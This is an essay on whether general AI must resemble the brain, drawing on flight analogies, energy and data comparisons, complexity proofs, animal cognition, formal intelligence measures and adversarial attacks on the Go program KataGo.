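In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, tried to get more out of the comparison. He was answering people who infer from the complexity of the brain that human-level AI must be a long way off. His argument goes roughly like this:

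1. The brain has many features that seem important to how it works and that nobody knows how to build.
2. Evolution would probably have given it such features even if a simple, wasteful design could be just as intelligent.
3. So we should expect to find these features whether AI is hard or easy, and finding them tells us almost nothing about which it is.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, for which Kokotajlo gives five reasons. Evolved creatures tend to baffle people even where a simple design would do. Before aeroplanes, people watched buzzards glide to the horizon without flapping and could not work out how they did it. Large brains use a lot of energy, so evolution favours clever ways of making do with a small one. A brain ten times as large would use about 200 watts, roughly twice what a resting person's whole body uses now. A longer childhood would give an animal more time to learn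 but also more time in which it might be eaten, which favours instincts. Refinements also arise easily in evolution, because millions of individuals are being tested anyway. Finally, an animal with a capable but blank brain might have no interest in reproducing, so much of the brain's complexity may control what an animal wants rather than what it can do.

Step 3 is about probability. Suppose we were certain to find such features if AI were hard, and 90% likely to find them if it were easy. Finding them would then multiply the odds that AI is hard by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which is very weak evidence.

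Kokotajlo allows that an appeal to the brain can have merit, but someone who names a feature that machines lack has to argue both that AI needs it and that engineers won't find it soon after they can build large enough networks. Both might be true of neuromodulators, the slow-acting chemicals that let an animal adapt within seconds, but pointing out that machines have nothing like them establishes neither.

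### One brain and one lifetime

Kokotajlo also used flight to think about when human-level AI might arrive. In a dialogue he wrote, an optimist says that once engineers can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, they will need only a few more years to work out the details. An optimist from the 1890s similarly predicts that once a motor delivers as much power per kilogram as a bird's muscle, somebody will soon fly.

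The optimist was right about engines. Before seeing any data, Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was what mattered. A research assistant then collected figures for engines of the period. The engines reached the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle around 1903, when the Wright brothers flew. The data are patchy, since many early engines are missing, some of the steam engines' weights include the whole locomotive, and the muscle figure comes from one bird species.

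Power matters so much because it can make up for poor design. The lift on a wing is

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × C

where C depends on the wing's shape and angle. If a designer's wing has only half the C of a good one, the plane must fly 1.4 times as fast to carry the same weight, because 1.4² is about 2. If the wing is otherwise no worse, the drag doubles. The power required is drag times speed, so it rises by a factor of 2 × 1.4, or 2.8. A designer whose engine gives 2.8 times the power for the same weight can therefore get away with a wing half as good.

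A powerful engine isn't enough to make every design fly, though. Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine more than four times as powerful as the Wrights' and not much heavier, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo allows for this, since he thinks engines explain only the decade in which people first flew, and insight explains who flew first. But control was a separate problem from power. His example of a craft powerful enough to need little design relied on a low centre of gravity to keep it upright, which doesn't work, as he later admitted.

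Whether AI has reached the milestone of one brain and one lifetime depends on how one counts, because Kokotajlo left "size" and "training time" vague on purpose. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second were probably enough to match a brain. At that rate, a lifetime of thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, comes to 10²⁴ operations. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 10²⁶ operations for training a recent leading model, or a hundred such lifetimes. But a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and the largest openly released models of 2025 had about one trillion. Machines are well past the milestone in training computation but may still be short of it in size, so the forecast is hard to score.

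### Where flight is a poor guide

Early aviators studied birds. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal published a book in 1889 on bird flight as the basis of aviation. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers controlled their gliders by twisting the wings too. But in 1941 Orville wrote that he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds. He compared watching birds to watching a magician, whose trick you can see only when you already know it. Whichever brother was right, their aeroplane shared a few principles with birds, such as curved wings and control by twisting.

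Artificial intelligence has a similar history. *The neuroscience of transformers* describes how neural networks took their basic design from the brain, but many successful early ones left out the feedback connections found throughout the cortex. So the disagreement is over how much of the brain to copy, and which parts.

In *Intelligence without representation*, Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots, told a story about copying the wrong parts. Some engineers of the 1890s who want to achieve artificial flight travel through time and spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. When they return, they start work on reclining seats and double-glazed windows. A few of them, who glimpsed an engine with its cover off, become preoccupied with it. Brooks called these few "connectionists", the usual name for researchers who worked on neural networks. The joke seems odd now, because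 the engine is one of the things that make an aeroplane fly, and neural networks have turned out to work very well.

With a theory of lift, the engineers would have known that they could leave out the seats. Flight now has such a theory, although much of its mathematics came after 1903 and the Wrights relied on testing small wings in a wind tunnel. Flight also has a test of success that everyone accepts, which is whether the machine stays in the air. Intelligence has no comparable theory or agreed test. The nearest thing to a lift equation is a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that predicts how well a larger model will guess the next word. It is much less reliable for predicting what the model will be able to do. These gaps weaken the analogy, but without a theory, nobody can show that today's engineers have copied only inessential features like the seats, either.

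Flight may also be an unusually encouraging example. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, whereas human-level intelligence has appeared only once. Nuclear fusion is a less encouraging example. It powers the Sun, and physicists have understood the basic reactions since the 1930s, but no power station runs on it yet. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence and would like to see a wider study of cases in which engineers had a natural model to work from.

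Aeroplanes still can't do much of what birds do. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit, weighing less than a kilogram, flew about 13,500 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days without stopping, using only its own fat as fuel. No aeroplane can do that and also land on a branch, find its own food and raise young. Airlines don't need these abilities, because they want only speed and carrying capacity. But the abilities matter for the generality claim, so aeroplanes are a better analogy for the task claim.

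### Twenty watts

People who want AI to stay closer to the brain usually start from things the brain does far more efficiently than machines. The brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs. According to the chart in Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, the largest training run up to August 2026 drew more than 100 megawatts, enough to run five million brains.

The energy needed to use a trained model is separate from the energy needed to train it. Google has estimated the energy its Gemini models use for a typical text reply, and Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues give estimates for large models in general in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*. Ostrovsky's figure for a free chatbot is higher, partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated the resources used to train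 Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| | Energy | A 20-watt brain could run for |
|---|---|---|
| Typical Gemini text reply (Google) | 0.24 watt-hours | 43 seconds |
| Typical query to a large model (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.31 watt-hours | 56 seconds |
| Free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message (Ostrovsky) | 0.6 watt-hours | 1.8 minutes |
| Long reasoning or work as an agent (Oviedo and colleagues) | over 3 watt-hours | over 9 minutes |
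| Training Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | 310 gigawatt-hours | 1.8 million years |

A person typing a 200-word answer at 40 words a minute takes five minutes, during which the brain uses about 1.7 watt-hours. The machine therefore already needs less energy than the brain to write a short reply. This comparison favours the brain, because it leaves out the energy used by the rest of the body, the person's home and their commute. By Epoch AI's figures for national energy use, the average American accounts for about 9,000 watts.

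Training a brain takes far less energy than training a large AI model. A brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in 30 years, and training Grok 4 took about 59,000 times as much. Epoch AI based its estimate for Grok 4 on vague public statements by xAI, so the true figure could be quite different. But a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, so the energy used to train it can be divided among all its users. If more than 59,000 people use Grok 4, each person's share of the final training run is less than a brain uses in 30 years. This excludes earlier experiments and abandoned models, which Ostrovsky reports use many times as much computation as the final run.

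High energy use makes AI expensive and may slow it down, but a machine that needs a megawatt to solve a problem can still solve it. Energy use could become a real limit if it kept growing. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, though Poleg reports a twentyfold rise since 2020, which works out nearer 65% a year. Hardware has been getting only about 40% more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Oviedo and colleagues think that improvements now in sight could together cut the energy used to run models by a factor of 8 to 20. Saving energy is a stronger reason to imitate the brain in a robot that has to carry its own battery than in a data centre.

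### A childhood of words

Children also learn from far less language than machines do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At the usual English rate of three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the 100 million estimated for a child.

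The ratio exaggerates the difference somewhat. Qwen3's text covers 119 languages and a lot of law, chemistry and computer code, which no 13-year-old knows. The Pythia models had learned much of their grammar after about 8 billion tokens, or 60 childhoods of words, which is still a lot but far less than 270,000.

Children also learn from what they see and touch. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. But what they see can't be the whole explanation, because children born blind also learn to talk.

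Kokotajlo used data to show how to turn a bad objection into a good one. The bad objection is simply that people learn from fewer examples than machines. That is not enough, because planes waste energy in a way that would kill a bird and still fly well. A better objection is that some work, such as running a company or leading an army, offers few examples to learn from, and mistakes in it do serious harm. A slow learner would have to make too many mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it had them. One would then have to show that the problem will last. Researchers have worked on it for decades, and larger networks do learn from less data, but the improvement may be too small for them to catch up with people.

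Kokotajlo found this argument respectable but wasn't persuaded. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would have to be as efficient as birds, or that learning to control them in the air would take a long time, and both predictions would have been wrong. Later that year a program called EfficientZero did better on average than human testers at 26 Atari games after about two hours' play at each, which was similar to the humans' practice time. Atari games are much simpler than running a company, so this shows only that artificial networks don't have to learn slowly.

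Data, like energy, is mainly a matter of cost when it is plentiful, but the objection has more force when data is scarce, because money can't buy a thousand examples of something that has happened only twice.

### Wiring that evolution supplied

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that innate structure, more than clever learning methods, explains why children and animals learn so quickly. He holds that most of what animals do is encoded in their genes, and that they are born with highly structured connections between their neurons, which let them learn the rest very fast.

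The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits in total. The brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, and identifying the target neuron of each would take about 37 bits, because there are some 86 billion neurons. A full list would therefore be about 600,000 times too long for the genome. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome must therefore encode the wiring in compressed form, presumably as general rules about which kinds of cell connect to which.

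If he is right, counting a child's words misrepresents how the child learns, because the child also benefits from hundreds of millions of years of selection among its ancestors. That weakens the objection from data, since a network that starts from random connections should be compared with a childhood plus the evolution that came before it. A trained language model can pick up a new word or format from an example or two in its instructions, without any change to its connections. Its long training may have given it some of what evolution gave the child.

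Zador's argument is a good reason to look at brains for ideas. Engineers have already gained a lot from one built-in structure, the layers they borrowed from the visual cortex. But it doesn't follow that they must use the brain's wiring. If Kokotajlo is right, some of that wiring exists to make animals want food and mates. A machine may also get its structure from training or from an engineer's invention instead. Zador presents the bottleneck as a route to artificial networks that learn quickly, so his argument is about how to build them more efficiently.

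### A proof that learning is intractable

The case for impossibility, or near-impossibility, comes from a mathematical proof. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program could do it, but they argue that nobody could find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

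They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves like a person. The requirement is very lenient:

chance that the program's behaviour is human-like ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number that a person might show in situation s, and ε is a small margin. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time she tries. Her data contain no errors, she can use any training method that anyone will ever invent, and she knows that a suitable program exists.

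Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. A time that doubles with each added bit grows much faster. If the number of calculations Ingenia needed doubled this way, situations that take 86 bits to describe, which is less than 11 characters of text, would use up the 10²⁶ calculations of a modern training run.

The proof works by contradiction:

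1. Take a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which.
2. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable.
3. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were behaviours.
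4. Test the program it produces on, say, 1,000 new strings. A coin would get about 500 right, give or take 16. If the program gets 600, a short program that predicts the labels must exist. If repeated attempts never beat the coin, there probably isn't one.
5. So a fast learning method would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts step 2. Ingenia can't have one.

van Rooij and colleagues draw large conclusions from this. They hold that any AI made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that falls far short of a human mind, or even of a single broad ability such as language or reasoning. Building the abilities separately wouldn't help, because combining them would then be intractable.

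### Whose behaviour is it?

The main objection concerns step 3. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out that Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. The puzzle's strings and labels can follow almost any pattern, including patterns that no person would produce. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on them completely, in which case it wouldn't solve the puzzle and there would be no contradiction. The proof works only if Ingenia's method is assumed to learn any pattern, which computer scientists already knew was too much to expect.

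Guerzhoy shows the proof's flaw by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The same proof would then show that no machine can learn to label the ImageNet photographs, which machines have done well for years. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which a program can do just by averaging the pixels.

This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The theorem establishes that for every fast learning method there is some pattern it can't learn, but not that human behaviour is one of those patterns. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people mostly speak in grammatical sentences, and chess players make legal moves. Worst-case results like this often have little effect in practice. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits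 we would expect if all such problems were easy, while the codes that depend on their being hard remain unbroken.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. One could instead look for some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. For example, a person with a pencil can encrypt a message using a secret key, and no machine could learn to predict the result without the key, but neither could another person. Guerzhoy claims only that it is still an open question whether human behaviour is learnable.

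The performance of existing AI systems is also hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusions. Van Rooij and colleagues say that these systems fail to meet even Ingenia's lenient standard. A language model choosing at random among 100,000 tokens would correctly guess the next token of a human text once in 100,000 attempts, and real models do vastly better. A theorem about how the required computation grows with problem size allows success on small problems, but a page of text has thousands of characters.

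Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human language. If producing them were intractable for any physical process, then either an absurdly unlikely event happened here, or computer scientists are wrong in their widely held but unproven belief that such problems are hard. This argument doesn't affect the theorem, because evolution wasn't learning from samples of human behaviour. But it does count against the broader claim, in the abstract of van Rooij and colleagues' paper, that creating human-level cognition is intractable in itself.

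Even a sound version of the proof would give engineers little reason to make their networks more like brains. Ingenia may choose any kind of program, and the theorem would rule them all out, including an exact simulation of a brain whose connections she has to learn from behaviour. It would not rule out scanning a real brain and copying its connections directly, since that doesn't involve learning from behaviour.

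## From skill at one task to general intelligence

Nobody has proved that general intelligence requires a brain-like design, but simple organisms don't show that it is possible without one. Each does a few things well, whereas general intelligence would cover most of the cognitive tasks people can do.

Skills found in different organisms do not add up to general intelligence. The slime mould finds short paths, the box jellyfish learns to dodge roots and crazy ants carry loads home. Together these skills cover quite a range, but no single organism has them all, and even combining them in one system would not make it general. If an engineer put a chess program, a calculator and a route planner in one box, the system would still need a way to recognise which kind of problem had come up, and to cope when it was none of the three.

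### Skills fitted to one way of life

Evolution fitted each organism's skills to the conditions it usually meets, so they can fail in other conditions. The slime mould's skills fail in a long dead end, and the crazy ants' fail when they reach a U-shaped barrier with a large load. The slime mould's work on mazes, railway maps and logic puzzles doesn't show that it can transfer a skill between problems, because the researchers were the ones who saw what these problems had in common.

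These organisms could have general intelligence even though they evolved to do a narrow range of tasks. Human brains evolved without needing to do algebra, yet people can do it. However, success at the kind of task evolution selected these organisms for is not evidence that they have general intelligence.

The examples are also a biased sample. According to an essay on animal minds in Asterisk magazine, researchers tend to choose species they already expect to do something interesting, and journals reward surprising skills. Few people would share a video of an animal failing a test, such as a salmon that doesn't recognise itself in a mirror. Suppose researchers tested 20 species on 50 tasks each, and ten of the 1,000 results were impressive. If only those ten became famous, readers would know of ten successes and no failures, although the success rate was 1%.

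### The wasp that kept checking her burrow

The best-known failure concerns a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. In the usual version of the story, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised the story, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

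*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre did report the forty repetitions, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested a related wasp over several days, and each time she stopped going in to check after four to seven repetitions. Dennett and Hofstadter took the story from the engineer Dean Wooldridge. One of the books in Wooldridge's references describes the Peckhams' result straight after Fabre's, but he left it out.

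The biologist Jane Brockmann ran the most thorough test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to 15 different places, one after another. Twelve wasps went back inside every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. In some related species, the wasp also has to go inside to turn round.

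Other experiments make digger wasps look much more capable. One species looks after several nests at once. It inspects each nest and remembers for the rest of the day how much food that nest needs. Another wasp, with a burrow on a steep slope, lost her caterpillar six times because it slid away while she turned round. On the seventh attempt she held it in place with her legs.

Some wasps do get stuck, but Keijzer seems right that the story is a poor guide to insects in general. It is as selective as the stories about clever slime moulds. Still, even the most flexible wasps were only adjusting how they got food into a burrow, which doesn't make them generalists.

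### Go programs with a blind spot

Machines that far outperform people can be rigid too. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, the strongest Go program anyone can download, learned mostly by playing against itself and is much better than any human champion.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. Searching more positions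 before each move helps KataGo only a little. Even when it searched ten million per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the program's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

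KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. This stopped the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- **More training on known attacks.** A new attacker beat KataGo's May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched deeply. Another had beaten the December 2023 network with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.
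- **An arms race.** The researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender, won 81% of games at a moderate search setting.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network is of a type first developed for images. The researchers replaced it with a transformer, the design behind language models, and it fell for the ring trick as well.

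Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find them all about equally easy to stop because they see the same trick each time. KataGo's developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, that the ring has an enormous number of possible versions. The program apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common, which is roughly what Kirsh meant by lacking a concept.

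None of this refutes the task claim, since KataGo still plays ordinary Go better than any person. But it does show that a system's skill can be narrower than its results suggest, even within a single game. (People have blind spots too, and go on seeing optical illusions after someone has explained them. But a person who had lost three games to the same trick would probably start to watch for it, while KataGo's network stays the same from one game to the next.)

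### A formula for generality

Measuring how general a system is requires a way to combine its results on many different tasks. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is right. The best guess with fair coins is always one head, but an intelligent player who noticed that the coins were biased would change strategy.

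Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It can be any game, puzzle or situation that a computer could simulate, including one that involves chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. No environment pays out more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
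- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we multiply reward by weight for every environment and add up the results.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's final score.

The sum runs over infinitely many environments, but a toy version with four shows how it works. Suppose their shortest programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, which are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long. A specialist gets the full reward in environment A and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets 0.6 in all four.

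| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist: reward × weight | Generalist: reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |
| B | 10 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15 |
| C | 110 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.075 |
| D | 111 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.075 |
| Υ | | | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The generalist scores higher overall, although the specialist is much better in A. A specialist in D would score only 0.125. But an agent that was perfect in A and B and useless in the other two would score 0.75, more than the generalist, so the broader agent doesn't always score higher.

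Legg and Hutter deliberately leave how the agent, π, works out of the formula, and say that π could even be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. On this definition a machine could be generally intelligent without being brain-like, but it doesn't follow that anyone can build one.

### Objections to the formula

No program can calculate K(μ) for every environment, so the measure can't be applied directly. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this in their earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, and suggested replacing K with a kind of complexity that is easier to calculate. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the idea into a practical test by using random programs from a simple programming language as environments.

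A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. Another computer might simulate D with the program 0 and A with the program 111. The specialist in A would then drop from 0.5 to 0.125, while the generalist would stay at 0.6. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes his earlier proof that for any environment, some computer gives it so much of the weight that it almost alone determines every agent's score.

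In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of computer can favour almost any agent. For any fixed pattern of behaviour, however silly, there is an environment that permanently stops giving rewards once the agent departs from the pattern. If the chosen computer gives this environment enough weight, agents that stick to the pattern can come close to the highest possible score, while a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to be as intelligent as possible can come close to the lowest. The paper concludes that the score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

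The usual reply is to allow only simple, natural computers. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but thought it could matter a lot for agents simpler than the computer itself. If so, the measure is least reliable for something like a slime mould. The 2011 test gave sensible results with the first simple language its designers tried, which is encouraging but limited evidence because it covers only one language.

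*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours simple environments. Environments that need programs of 100 bits or fewer, about 12 characters of text, determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments need longer programs. The rules of chess would take far more than 12 characters in most programming languages, so chess would hardly affect the score.

Legg and Hutter's formula measures how well an agent does on average when problems come up with certain probabilities. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argues that unless some set of probabilities is objectively correct, nothing can be universally intelligent in their sense. He thinks people are clearly more general than thermostats or bacteria, but that the abilities of some animals and AI systems may be so different from ours that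 neither they nor we are more general.

The generality claim avoids part of this problem because it refers to the cognitive tasks that people do. This makes it explicitly human-centred, and people can still disagree about which tasks to include and how much each should count.

### The look-up table

Easwaran was responding to an early 2026 commentary in Nature by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. According to Daily Nous, they argue that current AI systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". They point out that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and think we should judge machines the same way.

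The standard objection is that behaviour isn't enough to show that a machine is intelligent. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and gives the next line. It would talk like an intelligent person, but all the intelligence would belong to the programmers. In the Daily Nous discussion, a reader asked the philosopher Tim Maudlin whether a system that worked very differently from people could ever do well enough for him to call it intelligent on its results alone. Maudlin answered that it could not, and that the look-up table proves it.

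Nobody could build the table, because it would need too many entries. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that each letter of English text carries about one bit of information, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with every letter. There would be about 10³⁰¹ plausible conversations of 1,000 letters, which is less than a page, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that this doesn't matter, because the table is meant to show only that intelligent behaviour and intelligence are different.

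That seems right as a point about definitions, but the size of the table matters for real machines. Even if a language model had a trillion connections and each stored a whole conversation, it would hold almost none of the table's 10³⁰¹ conversations. A model that responds sensibly to conversations nobody has had before must be doing something other than looking them up. Maudlin adds that language models show how small an unintelligent system with good answers can be, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what the dispute is about.

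Maudlin has a better argument about evidence. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple is real, but not in a town where many people make convincing wax apples. Likewise, when a person without a phone answers a hard question, we know a lot about how they did it. We know less about how a machine did it, so the same answer is weaker evidence of intelligence. This is a good reason to test machines more thoroughly than people, but it is not a reason to ignore the results.

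The generality claim is about what a system can do, so a look-up table that matched people across most cognitive tasks would satisfy it, even if we thought the table was stupid. How a system produces its answers still matters in practice, because we can't test everything. Someone who has learned to add can add numbers they have never seen, but a table of sums contains only the sums listed in it. Real systems may store some answers and work out others. A model that was trained on an exam's questions may repeat the stored answers, and we could then infer little from its score about how it would do on other questions.

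Other readers questioned the commentary's definition. The commentary starts from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but it dismisses the demand for a body as a human-centred bias. Daniel Story found this puzzling, because the definition is itself based on humans. If controlling one's hands counts as a cognitive task, the household robots of 2026 are still some way behind people. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. The commentary argues that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, since an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent.

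### Lessons from testing animals

Psychologists have studied animals' minds for more than a century without being able to interview their subjects. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that researchers shouldn't explain an action by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. The usual illustration is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. Hans was reading the questioner's body language, and he usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

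Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, see a similar mistake in AI research. Networks that identify objects in photographs rely mostly on superficial features such as texture, although they can seem to recognise the objects as people do. As a result, changes too small for a person to notice can make their accuracy collapse.

Morgan's canon needs care when applied to machines, because it is not obvious which of their abilities are "lower". Recalling a million facts would be extraordinary for a person but is easy for a computer, so memory is often the first explanation to rule out. A tester can do this by writing new questions, or by changing details of an old question that should not affect its difficulty.

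The opposite error is to conclude that an animal or machine lacks an ability because it doesn't show that ability the way a person would. According to Asterisk, gibbons seemed unable to use tools until researchers hung the tools from a branch. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are bad at picking things up off the ground. Dogs did badly on a test of tracking a hidden reward because the container used to move the reward distracted them.

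Voudouris and colleagues give arithmetic as an example from AI. Language models read text in chunks, so a model may read "100" as one chunk and a longer number as several chunks of different lengths. That makes it hard to line up the digits in a long sum. The models did much better when researchers reduced this problem, so some of their mistakes had come from the way they read numbers.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, call the two errors "mind projection" and "mind blindness". Always making one error to avoid the other doesn't solve the problem. In a good experiment, the competing explanations predict different results, as they do when Hans's questioner doesn't know the answer.

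*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to give machines the kinds of test that psychologists give animals. A program or a person steers a small creature round a simulated arena to collect rewards. The main set of tests has 300 tasks, each in three versions, divided into ten levels. In one task, a reward rolls behind a wall after the lights go out, and the player has to work out where it went. One level repeats earlier kinds of task with the walls or floor in different colours, which should make no difference to a player who understands the tasks.

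The two best programs from a competition did better than children aged six to ten at fetching food in an open arena, but much worse overall. The comparison also included a program with a few handwritten rules, such as heading for visible food. It would have come 27th out of 64 in the competition. Dreamer-v3, an advanced learning program, would have come 25th, and moving at random would have come 60th. These results quantify Morgan's canon by showing how well a player can score without understanding anything. They are weak evidence about the much more capable systems of 2026, but the method still works. Scoring each of the ten levels separately also reveals weaknesses that a single total would hide.

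### General but uneven

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still play very well, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. By that standard, the language models of 2026 are a great advance. A single model can translate a letter, write a program, explain a contract and play a game whose rules it has just read. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture had no special training in mathematics. These systems are much better evidence than any slime mould that general intelligence doesn't require working like a human brain, although learning from human writing may have made them partly brain-like.

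AI systems' abilities are still uneven, even within one kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) looks at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October the company's AI agents completed an estimated 46% of these without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that delivers a model to its users. A person might also be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other, so unevenness alone doesn't make a system narrow.

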